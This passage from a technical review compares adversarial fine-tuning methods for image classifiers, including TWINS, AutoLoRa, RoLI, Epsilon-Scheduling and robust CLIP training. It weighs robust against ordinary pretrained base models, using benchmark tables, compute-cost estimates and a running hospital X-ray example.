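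In these tests, the base model was still trained on clean images of every class. Losch and colleagues then froze its features and trained a small head with one hidden layer for each new task. A base model trained with attacks on only 30% of its images transferred nearly as much robustness as a fully adversarially trained one, both from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from the ImageNet subset to Caltech-256 and flowers. They had to give the attacked images extra weight in the loss. When they attacked only ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, this weighting raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%.

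This could greatly reduce the computation needed to train the base model. With seven attack steps, attacking 30% of the images takes $1+0.3\times7=3.1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, instead of eight times. That is about 60% less computation for the part of the proposal that needs the most.

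## Experiments with adversarial training on the new task

When clean adaptation loses too much robustness, a developer can still start from a pretrained base model but train it adversarially on the new task. This takes little computation if the task is small. The hospital could train on its 800 X-rays for 50 passes, with seven attack steps per batch, using less than a third of the computation of one ordinary pass through ImageNet. For a task with millions of images, the extra computation would matter.

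A robust base model is needed only if adversarial training on the new task works better from it than from an ordinary one. Three papers from 2023 argued that the base model should be robust, and each proposed a way to make better use of its robustness. A later paper argued that ordinary base models can also work if the attacks used in training are weak at first.

### Random, ordinary and robust starting points

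In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from three starting points: random parameters, an ordinary ImageNet model, and an ImageNet model adversarially trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Starting point | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
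| Ordinary | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

The robust base model was clearly best on every task, but the ordinary one reached between two-thirds and four-fifths of its robust accuracy and did far better than random parameters on birds and dogs. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness".

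### Keeping the pretraining statistics

Plain adversarial fine-tuning may lose some of the base model's robustness. Penalizing drift from the original features, which had preserved some robustness in clean adaptation, did not solve this. On CIFAR-10 the penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech-256 it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the penalty constrains the features too much for the network to learn the new task.

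Their method, TWINS, instead preserves the means and standard deviations in the batch normalisation layers. It trains two networks that share all their weights but normalise features differently. The adaptive network uses the statistics of the current batch, and the frozen network uses those stored during pretraining. At each step, the developer attacks the adaptive network, sends half of the attacked images through each network, and updates the shared weights to reduce the combined loss. Only the adaptive network is needed after training, and TWINS adds almost no computation to training or running the classifier.

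The choice of normalisation statistics can change how strongly an attack affects later layers. For example, a feature might have a standard deviation of 2 in pretraining but only 0.5 on the new task. If an attacker shifts that feature by 0.5, normalising with the pretraining statistics reduces the shift to 0.25, while normalising with the new statistics increases it to 1.0.

TWINS also changes the training dynamics. With ordinary batch normalisation, halving a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged but doubles the gradient. Developers usually add a penalty that shrinks the weights, so the gradients grow and become noisier. The frozen network does not have this problem. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy ended 2.4 points below its peak with plain adversarial training and 0.8 points below with TWINS. When Liu and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with zeros and ones, both accuracies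 fell, though on some datasets they stayed above those of plain adversarial training. The stored statistics and the changed training dynamics therefore both seem to contribute.

TWINS made modest gains over five datasets, raising clean accuracy by an average of 2.2 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.2. Robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 but fell slightly on Caltech-256 and the birds dataset.

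### Separating clean and adversarial training

Many developers train on clean and attacked images together, with a loss such as

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities and $\beta$ sets the weight of that term. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, found that the gradients of the two terms often point in very different directions. If the gradients are equally long and at right angles, a small step along their sum makes 71% as much progress on each term as a step of the same length devoted to that term alone. At 120 degrees, it makes only 50%.

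AutoLoRa gives the two objectives separate parameters. Clean images pass through the base model plus a low-rank update, and their loss trains only that update and the head. Attacked images pass through the base model alone, which learns to give them the correct label and to match the probabilities that the low-rank branch assigns to the clean versions. The developer discards the branch after training. AutoLoRa also sets the learning rate and loss weights automatically, so the hospital doesn't have to search for settings for each new task.

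AutoLoRa was about 1.2 points more accurate than TWINS under AutoAttack on average across six datasets, with both ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18. With ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of TWINS on every dataset.

Xu and colleagues also varied the radius used to pretrain the ResNet-18 base model. The table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255, first with the combined loss above and then with AutoLoRa. A pretraining radius of zero means an ordinary base model.

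| Pretraining radius | CIFAR-100, combined loss | CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa | Textures, combined loss | Textures, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 27.2% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 1/255 | 26.3% | 30.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% |
| 4/255 | 30.1% | 32.7% | 23.5% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 31.4% | 33.3% | 25.5% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-100, changing the fine-tuning method doubled the ordinary base model's robust accuracy and brought it within about six points of the robust base models. On the texture photographs, the ordinary model stayed far behind with either method. The amount of data may explain much of this difference, since CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and the texture dataset has 2,760, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

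Pretraining at only 1/255 gave most of the benefit, even though the final attack was eight times as large. So a base model may not need to withstand attacks as strong as those the finished classifier will face, as long as developers run adversarial training again on the new task.

### Training the head first

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for a robust base model by comparing several ways of updating it. These are their results for a vision transformer, again measured as accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255. All the fine-tuning was adversarial.

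| Parameters trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary base | CIFAR-10, robust base | Caltech-256, ordinary base | Caltech-256, robust base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 48.2% |
| Adapters and head | 29.1% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 46.5% |
| Low-rank updates and head | 47.7% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 45.2% |
| All | 50.5% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 36.7% |

Training only the head fails with an ordinary base model, as it did in clean adaptation. Adding small layers works better but still does badly on Caltech-256. Training every parameter on CIFAR-10, however, leaves the two base models about one point apart. Pretraining on more data did not replace adversarial pretraining. A fully fine-tuned CLIP model reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech-256.

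On Caltech-256, the robust base model did best when only the head changed, and training everything cost it more than 11 points. A likely cause is that full fine-tuning normally starts with a random head. Let $w_j$ be the head's row of weights for class $j$, $p_j$ the predicted probability of that class, and $y$ the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the representation $v$ is

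$$\nabla_v L=\sum_j p_j w_j-w_y .$$

Training moves the representation against this gradient, towards $w_y$ and away from the average of all the rows. While the rows are random, the first updates push the features of every fracture image in an arbitrary direction, and the base model's weights change to produce that shift. The attack is also poorly aimed at this stage, because it targets a head whose scores don't yet mean anything. Once the head is trained, $w_y$ points towards features that already identify fractures, and the gradient is smaller because the head gives the correct class a higher probability.

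Hua and colleagues therefore train in two stages, a method they call Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). They first train the head adversarially with the base model fixed, then continue adversarial training with more parameters trainable. Compared with starting from a randomly initialized head, this raised average clean accuracy by 3.88 points and average accuracy under PGD by 2.44 points across five datasets and four ways of updating a Swin transformer.

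Most of the average gain in robustness comes from one dataset. On dog breeds, robust accuracy with full fine-tuning rose from 24.8% to 45.6%, but training the head alone had already reached 45.5%, so the second stage added almost nothing. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, so the transfer is unusually easy for an ImageNet model. The average gain in robust accuracy over the other four datasets is only 0.7 points. Full fine-tuning benefited more than the partial updates, with gains of 6.3 points on Caltech-256 and 0.5 to 1.8 on the other three.

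Training the head adversarially before full fine-tuning takes extra time, and ordinary training gives part of the benefit. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached 49.1% robust accuracy from a random head, 52.9% from an ordinarily trained head, and 55.4% from an adversarially trained one. The paper's comparison with TWINS and AutoLoRa is weaker evidence that training the head first helps, because those methods used ResNet-50 instead of Swin. Even with a random head, full fine-tuning of Swin was more robust on average than either method.

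### Why a fixed radius can fail

Most public base models are not robust, and *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* studies whether developers can use them anyway. It tests six such models on five datasets: birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and Caltech-256. The models are a vision transformer, a Swin transformer, a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network), and two models trained in the style of CLIP.

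With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on clean validation images rises from the first epoch, or pass through the training data. With adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed radius, it can stay near zero for many epochs. At a radius of 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on cars, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. The longer validation accuracy took to pass 5%, the lower final accuracy tended to be, with a correlation coefficient above 0.9 in magnitude.

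The correlation does not prove that the delay causes the failure, since a base model poorly suited to a task might both start late and finish badly. The researchers list other possible causes as an open question. But a late start leaves less time to learn, which suggests a simple remedy.

The remedy is Epsilon-Scheduling, which lets the model learn the task before it faces the full attack. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the target radius, the radius at epoch $t$ is

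$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

The researchers used $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. With a target radius of 4/255, the model trains on clean images until epoch 12, and the attack radius then rises to 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and the full 4/255 at epoch 37. Skipping the attack while the radius is zero saves about a fifth of the computation, assuming seven attack steps.

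### What the schedule improves

The largest improvement was for the CLIP ConvNeXt on cars. At a fixed radius of 4/255, it reached 2.8% clean accuracy and 1.6% robust accuracy. With the schedule, these rose to 90.9% and 74.1%. For the Swin transformer on Caltech-256, clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.4%, but robust accuracy fell from 57.2% to 56.4%. At 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset but lowered robust accuracy in nine of them. At 8/255, where a fixed radius usually failed outright, the schedule raised robust accuracy in nearly every case.

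To summarise such trade-offs, the paper introduces expected robustness, the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

The tester measures accuracy at steps of 1/255 and estimates the area under the curve. The Swin transformer's expected robustness on Caltech-256 rose from 69.2% to 72.0%. The average suits a service that faces a mixture of clean images and attacks of different sizes. It is less suitable for the hospital if anyone who tampers with an X-ray can use the full radius. On dog breeds, for example, the vision transformer's expected robustness rose from 36.9% to 41.6%, but its accuracy at 4/255 fell from 20.0% to 15.7%.

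The gradual rise seems to be essential. When the researchers trained Swin on clean car images for 12 epochs and then jumped to 4/255, clean accuracy fell to 1.9%. A steady rise over all 50 epochs, with no clean phase, gave 82.3% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, close to the standard schedule's 84.7% and 43.2%. A rise from epoch 5 to epoch 25 increased robust accuracy to 48.6% but reduced clean accuracy by 3.6 points. The best schedule therefore depends on how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to give up.

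Most of these results use a 10-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The researchers also ran AutoAttack on Swin for cars and aircraft, which lowered robust accuracy by only about a point. They did not report AutoAttack results for the CLIP ConvNeXt, so its 74.1% is less certain.

Other training settings also matter. On the bird dataset at 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 8.3% robust accuracy with a fixed radius and 8.7% with the schedule. Liu and colleagues had reached 19.7% with the same architecture and a fixed radius. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups used different pretrained weights and optimisers, but it shows that a fixed radius can do better than 8.3%.

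### Training a small set of parameters

Partial updates had looked especially weak with ordinary base models, but later work found that the choice of which parameters to update can make a large difference. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) run adversarial training for one epoch and record the average size of each parameter's gradient. They then train only the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients.

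On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary vision transformer reached 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when adversarial training updated only the parameters with the largest adversarial gradients. Full adversarial fine-tuning reached 41.2% and low-rank updates 38.6%. Low-rank updates did much worse than the other two methods on Tiny ImageNet, reaching 4.9%, compared with 14.3% for the selected parameters and 14.9% for full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 under the weaker PGD attack, updating a random 5% of the parameters gave only 11.9%, compared with 44.4% for those with the largest adversarial gradients.

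The method reduces peak memory from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes but takes as long per step as full fine-tuning, because it still computes every gradient. Wang and colleagues used only ordinary base models, so their results don't show whether a robust model would have done better.

### Ordinary and robust base models under the same training

The most direct evidence comes from *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, which also fine-tuned robust versions of four of its architectures. The table gives clean and robust accuracy at 4/255 for the ConvNeXt models.

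| Base model | Radius during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary | Scheduled | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| CLIP | Fixed | 3.1% / 2.5% | 61.8% / 42.1% | 2.8% / 1.6% |
| CLIP | Scheduled | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
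| Robust | Scheduled | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

The schedule closes the gap in clean accuracy between the ordinary and robust ConvNeXt, but the ordinary model still trails in robust accuracy by 24 points on aircraft, 6 on Caltech-256 and 11 on cars, even though its pretraining dataset is larger. The gaps are wider for the vision transformer and ResNet-50, at 14 to 31 points. The exception is the CLIP ConvNeXt, which beats the robust model by almost six points on cars but loses to it on the other two tasks. Its pretraining data, about two billion captioned images, may include many named car models.

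The paper therefore refutes the idea that ordinary base models are useless for adversarial fine-tuning. With a suitable schedule they can produce accurate classifiers with substantial robustness, and at least one beat a robust competitor. But a robust base model still usually gives more robustness at the target radius, which is the main reason to pay for one. *(The comparison in Hua and colleagues' work points the same way: on Caltech-256 at 8/255, their robust Swin with a pretrained head reached 55.4%, against 38.7% for the ordinary Swin with the schedule.)*

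The table also shows that the best training method depends on the base model. Scheduling lowered the robust ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack by 12 points on aircraft, probably because the early clean epochs erased some of its initial robustness. A developer with a robust base model should generally keep the radius fixed if robustness at that radius is the priority.

The amount of computation and data may also matter. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that robust base models do better when resources for fine-tuning are limited, while ordinary supervised ones do best with enough compute. The hospital can afford the compute, but it has only 800 X-rays. Even when fine-tuned on the 2,760 texture photographs, an ordinary base model reached only about a third of a robust one's accuracy under attack.

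## Benchmarks of pretrained models, perturbation types and training time

The experiments above compare a few base models at a time, and their results are hard to combine because each team chose its own datasets, attacks and settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, by researchers at Université Laval, the Quebec AI institute Mila and other organisations, trains and tests 40 base models in the same way. Its six datasets have between 1,020 and 6,922 training images each, so it is the large study closest to the hospital's situation.

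### How the benchmark works

Five of the datasets contain photographs of objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars, and the sixth contains aerial images of land use. The base models have between 5 and 90 million parameters and include convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two. All the fine-tuning is adversarial, with a ten-step attack at 4/255. The researchers adapted each model in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and training only the head for 50 epochs. They used two losses, plain adversarial training and TRADES, which is the combined loss on clean and attacked images from the previous section with $\beta=1$. This makes 240 combinations of model, method and loss, or 1,440 configurations over the six datasets.

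Every classifier was tested on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow, and on images attacked under three separate limits. The limits were 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 2 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and 75 in the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The attacks come from AutoAttack, but the appendix describes cycling through the available perturbations from one image to the next. If each image faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the reported robust accuracies are higher than the full test would give.

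Five kinds of test on six datasets give 30 accuracies per combination. The sum score adds them up, so a perfect classifier would score 30. The Borda score uses ranks. In each of the 30 tests, a combination earns one point for each of the 79 others with the same adaptation method that it outranks, so the maximum is 2,370.

Ranks can be misleading when accuracies are low. With head-only training, one version of EfficientNet, a small convolutional network, came tenth out of 80 on the Borda score, even though its sum score of 0.54 was about what random guessing would get on these datasets (0.55). This is probably because it gave nearly every image the same answer. An attack can hardly change such a classifier's answers, so it still gets about 1% of a 100-class test right and ranks above an otherwise accurate classifier that gets nothing right under attack.

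### Short and long adaptation

The table compares the best result from any robust base model with the best from any ordinary one. Each average accuracy is a sum score divided by 30.

| Adaptation | Best Borda rank, robust | Best Borda rank, ordinary | Best average accuracy, robust | Best average accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 5 epochs | 1st | 5th | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Head only, 50 epochs | 1st | 9th | 30.4% | 27.0% |
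| Full, 50 epochs | 9th | 1st | 55.4% | 66.0% |

Robust base models took the top four places in the Borda ranking after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, and the top eight with head-only training. However, they led by only two or three points in average accuracy, and all these classifiers were poor. Full fine-tuning for 50 epochs more than doubled the best average accuracy.

With that much training, the best base model was a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters and ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a collection of about 14 million images. Its average rank over the 30 tests was about fourth. The best classifier on each of the six datasets was a convolutional network, and for the object photographs and the land-use images it had over 80% accuracy in all five kinds of test.

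This seems to conflict with the Epsilon-Scheduling experiments, where a robust ConvNeXt was more robust than an ordinary one at the same radius. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since 12 of the benchmark's 30 tests involve no attacker and measure performance on clean or corrupted images. The benchmark also tuned learning rates separately for each configuration, which may have prevented failures that are common with ordinary base models at a fixed radius.

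### Only five robust base models

The benchmark is much better evidence about ordinary base models than about robust ones. Only five of its 40 models are robust, all trained on ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that most of the earlier experiments used. The winning ConvNeXt had a different kind of pretraining from these five and over ten times as many images.

A fairer comparison keeps the architecture, the pretraining images and the fine-tuning loss the same. The full rankings allow ten such comparisons for each adaptation method:

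| Adaptation | Robust model ahead on Borda score | Robust model ahead on sum score |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 5 epochs | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Head only, 50 epochs | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Full, 50 epochs | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

After long fine-tuning, neither kind of pretraining has an overall advantage. With TRADES, the large ConvNeXt averaged 55.4% after robust pretraining and 54.7% after ordinary pretraining on the same images. Ordinary pretraining on the larger collection raised this to 66.0%, so the amount of data appears to matter more than the kind of pretraining. But a smaller ConvNeXt did worse with the larger collection, averaging 50.2% instead of 52.0%. The benchmark includes no model with robust pretraining on the larger collection, a combination that might have both advantages.

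The effect of robust pretraining also varied a lot by architecture. It helped the ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer after long fine-tuning, while the larger vision transformer did better with ordinary pretraining. It is hard to accept the paper's suggestion that robust pretraining has limited returns in larger models, because only two of the large base models are robust and that transformer is one of them. The researchers gave each configuration 140 minutes of computation to search for good settings, so larger models had fewer trials. None of the models has more than about 90 million parameters, and many current base models are far bigger.

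Another finding is that robust base models do better after long fine-tuning with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. This held for the best classifier on five of the six datasets. But all five robust models had plain adversarial pretraining, so the different loss was always TRADES. TRADES also did better overall in the benchmark, so the result may only show that it is a good loss.

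### Perturbations that were not part of training

A shared base model would be more useful if resistance to one kind of perturbation carried over to others. To test this in the benchmark, the researchers trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and measured how similarly each pair of test types ranked the classifiers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Agreement averaged 0.80 over all configurations and 0.71 for those with robust base models. Clean accuracy agreed most closely with accuracy on common corruptions and least with accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks.

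These correlations can help a developer choose between classifiers, but they don't tell how much robustness carries over. If a new attack lowered every classifier's accuracy by 40 points, the rankings would still match perfectly. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, which supplied four of the five robust base models, give more direct evidence. Their comparison uses the benchmark's three attack limits on ImageNet models that had trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

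| Model | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 89 million parameters | 75.6% | 54.3% | 48.5% | 23.7% |
| Vision transformer, 87 million | 73.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ResNet-50, 25 million | 65.9% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |

The $\ell_1$ attacker can turn 75 pixel values from black to white, while the attacks in training changed each value by at most four levels. All three models lost accuracy against this attacker, and the ResNet-50 lost nearly all of it. Small design choices also affect robustness. Standard ConvNeXts first cut the image into separate patches. When Singh and colleagues replaced this step with two overlapping convolutional layers in a small ConvNeXt, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 24.5% under $\ell_1$ attacks and by less than a point under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A developer who trains a base model for many users could make this change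 once, with almost no extra resources.

Robustness learned at one perturbation radius carries over only partly to larger radii, even within the same norm. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 at several radii. Under attack at 8/255, it reached 36.6% accuracy after training at 4/255 and 43.1% after training at 8/255. Training at the larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 84.1%.

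Their remedy is one network that takes the expected radius as an extra input and adjusts its features accordingly. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% accuracy at a radius of 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger version reached only 21.8% at the same radius, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that radius. A defender also has to choose the radius input without knowing how strong the attack will be.

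Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found that robustness gains did not carry over between two natural corruptions, blur and noise. They fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with one of the two corruptions, then tested it on 1,000 new pictures. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones. Training on noise helped with noise but not with blur. Neither noticeably changed accuracy on clean pictures.

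The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to these corruptions, and the study includes no attacker. It covers only one kind of blur and one kind of noise, so training on one corruption might still help with similar ones, such as another kind of blur. But the results suggest that a hospital with both blurry and noisy scanners should include both problems in its training images.

### Why the attack takes most of the time

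Zhao and Bagchi timed the fine-tuning of a Swin transformer on Caltech-256 for 40 epochs, using one A100 graphics processor. Their times in hours were:

| Parameters trained | Clean images | FGSM, one step | PGD, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.26 | 3.86 | 13.50 |
| Head only | 0.71 | 2.33 | 11.98 |

Training only the head cuts the time for clean adaptation by more than two-thirds, but the time for PGD training by only 11%. In both rows, PGD adds about 11.3 hours to the clean time, or 1.6 hours per attack step. FGSM, which has one step, adds 1.6 hours. The attack takes the same time in both rows because computing how each pixel affects the loss requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network, even when most parameters are fixed.

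An operation count in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) helps explain the measured ratios. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one to compute the loss and two for the backward pass, which finds the gradients for both the features and the parameters. An attack step doesn't need the parameter gradients, so it takes about two. Seven attack steps and an update therefore take $7\times2+3=17$ forward passes instead of 3, or 5.7 times as many. The measured ratio was 6.0, compared with the usual estimate of $K+1=8$. For head-only training, a clean step needs little more than one forward pass, so the estimated ratio is about 15, compared with a measured ratio of 16.9.

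The ratio of adversarial to clean training time also depends on the system. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 took 19.6 hours, only 2.7 times the 7.3 hours for clean fine-tuning.

These timings make one of the benchmark's recommendations less attractive, namely using adversarial head-only training to predict, with little compute, which configurations will do best after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Head-only training predicted this better than 5 epochs of full fine-tuning did, but it also ran for 50 epochs. For the Swin transformer, it would take nearly as long as the full fine-tuning it is meant to replace.

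### Single-step attacks from a robust start

Reducing the number of attack steps saves far more time than reducing the number of trained parameters. The usual objection to single-step training is catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi saw this when they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech-256 with FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD ended near zero. They did not see it at 4/255 or 8/255 when they started from robust Swin and vision transformers.

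With the Swin transformer, FGSM was about four times faster than PGD. Compared with PGD, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, on average across five datasets and four ways of updating the model, and raised clean accuracy by 0.35 and 1.21 points. AutoAttack gave a similar result on the two datasets where it was used, with an average gap of at most half a point.

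FGSM works well only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the permitted region. Zhao and Bagchi compared FGSM and PGD perturbations directly and found that they were similar at small radii but diverged as the radius grew. Overfitting began at a radius of 12/255 with full fine-tuning but did not appear with head-only training, even at 32/255. They attribute this to the fixed base model, which limits how far the features can change and so gives the network less opportunity to learn a defence that works only against FGSM.

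They didn't test FGSM from an ordinary pretrained model, so the stability may come from pretraining in general. The comparison with training from scratch also changes the architecture, from a transformer to a ResNet-50. For a developer who already has a robust transformer, though, these doubts matter little, and FGSM looks like a sensible default. It even works with RoLI, which trains adversarially twice. Using FGSM in both stages on dog breeds at 8/255 reduced the total time from 749 to 182 minutes and robust accuracy from 36.6% to 35.3%.

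### When a robust base model pays for itself

Suppose a developer spends $P$ hours adversarially training a base model, and users then fit each new task with clean linear probing instead of adversarial full fine-tuning. If each task takes $T_{\text{adv}}$ hours with adversarial training and $T_{\text{clean}}$ hours without it, the number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

$$n=\frac{P}{T_{\text{adv}}-T_{\text{clean}}}.$$

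With the Swin timings, each task saves $13.50-0.71=12.79$ hours. If $P$ were 1,000 hours, the time saved would equal $P$ after about 78 tasks. For a rough sense of scale, Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 A100 processor-hours for their whole study, which included dozens of training runs. They started from public models with ordinary pretraining, so $P$ would cover only the adversarial stage.

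The answer depends heavily on what clean probing replaces:

| Method that clean probing replaces | Hours saved per task | Tasks needed to recover 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, all parameters | 12.79 | 78 |
| PGD, head only | 11.27 | 89 |
| FGSM, all parameters | 3.15 | 318 |
| FGSM, head only | 1.62 | 617 |

The FGSM rows apply to a developer without a robust base model only if FGSM training is also stable when it starts from an ordinary one. If it is, the developer can do adversarial training with less compute, which weakens the case for avoiding it.

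Caltech-256 is also a much larger task than the hospital's. Zhao and Bagchi used PGD training on the whole Swin transformer with 2,040 flower photographs, and 20 epochs took only 34 minutes. At that rate, the hospital's 800 X-rays would take about 13 minutes. Even if clean probing took no time, the base model would have to be used for about 4,500 tasks of this size to recover 1,000 hours. For small tasks, saving computation is a weak reason to train a robust base model. A better reason is that it may give a more robust classifier when there are few labelled images.

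The calculation assumes that the two methods produce equally robust classifiers, but they usually don't. In the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, classifiers with a cleanly trained head had about half the robust accuracy of classifiers adversarially trained on the new task. Even when the head is trained adversarially, robust accuracy can be much lower than with full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust Swin transformer reached 35.2% accuracy under PGD with head-only training and 60.1% with full fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, however, head-only training was slightly better, at 53.4% against 50.2%.

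A fair calculation would therefore set a minimum robust accuracy and compare the shortest training time needed to reach it from each base model. Clean probing saves time only if it meets that minimum. Otherwise the user still has to run adversarial training and saves none of the 12.79 hours, unless the robust base model allows a shorter run.

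## Vision-language models tested on new sets of classes

Most of the classifiers above needed training on their own task, and the in-context learners needed labelled examples. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to captions, needs neither. The user gives it a list of class names, and it picks the one that best fits the image. This makes it the closest practical example of one model working as many different classifiers.

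### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn images and texts into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained both on about 400 million images with captions, so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's. To build a classifier, the user writes a text $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model scores each class by the cosine similarity

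$$s_k(x)=\frac{g(x)^\top\psi(t_k)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|\psi(t_k)\|}.$$

The text vectors serve as the rows of weights in a linear head. A factory that sorts turbine blades into "cracked" and "intact" could therefore add "corroded" by typing one more word. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. If the image encoder resists attack, a classifier built from any list of class names can benefit.

The method works only for subjects that the pretraining covered well. In *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a large CLIP model classified 93.2% of pet photographs correctly but only 52.0% of images in PCAM, a two-class set of tissue samples, which is about what guessing would get. The hospital therefore can't assume that the word "fracture" will work on its X-rays.

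### Why small perturbations defeat it

CLIP's original training included no attacks, and an attacker who has the model can compute how each pixel affects the similarities. The same large model's accuracy averaged 73.1% on 13 datasets without an attack and 0.0% under attacks with a radius of 2/255.

The reasoning behind the margin test also applies here, with text vectors replacing the trained head and all vectors scaled to length 1. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on 256 ImageNet pictures turned ordinary CLIP's image vectors by 34 degrees on average, a shift of 0.58. If the text vectors of two classes are 0.5 apart, that shift can change the gap between their scores by up to 0.29, so an attack can easily flip the prediction for an X-ray whose two scores differ by 0.08. After the strongest version of their training, the average turn was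 5.6 degrees, which can change the gap by at most 0.05.

### Training against ImageNet's class names

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced TeCoA, the first method for making CLIP robust on unseen tasks. The developer computes text vectors for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, keeps them fixed, and adversarially trains the image encoder on ImageNet pictures. The loss is the cross-entropy over the similarities between the image's vector and the 1,000 text vectors. This raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

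The training also damages the model's knowledge of other classes. The loss depends only on the similarities to 1,000 fixed vectors, so training can distort the representation so that it no longer matches other text. With a training radius of 4/255, the large model's accuracy at identifying the exact car model in clean pictures fell from 77.9% to 37.9%, while its clean accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

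### Keeping the original representation

Schlarmann and colleagues avoid the class names altogether. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

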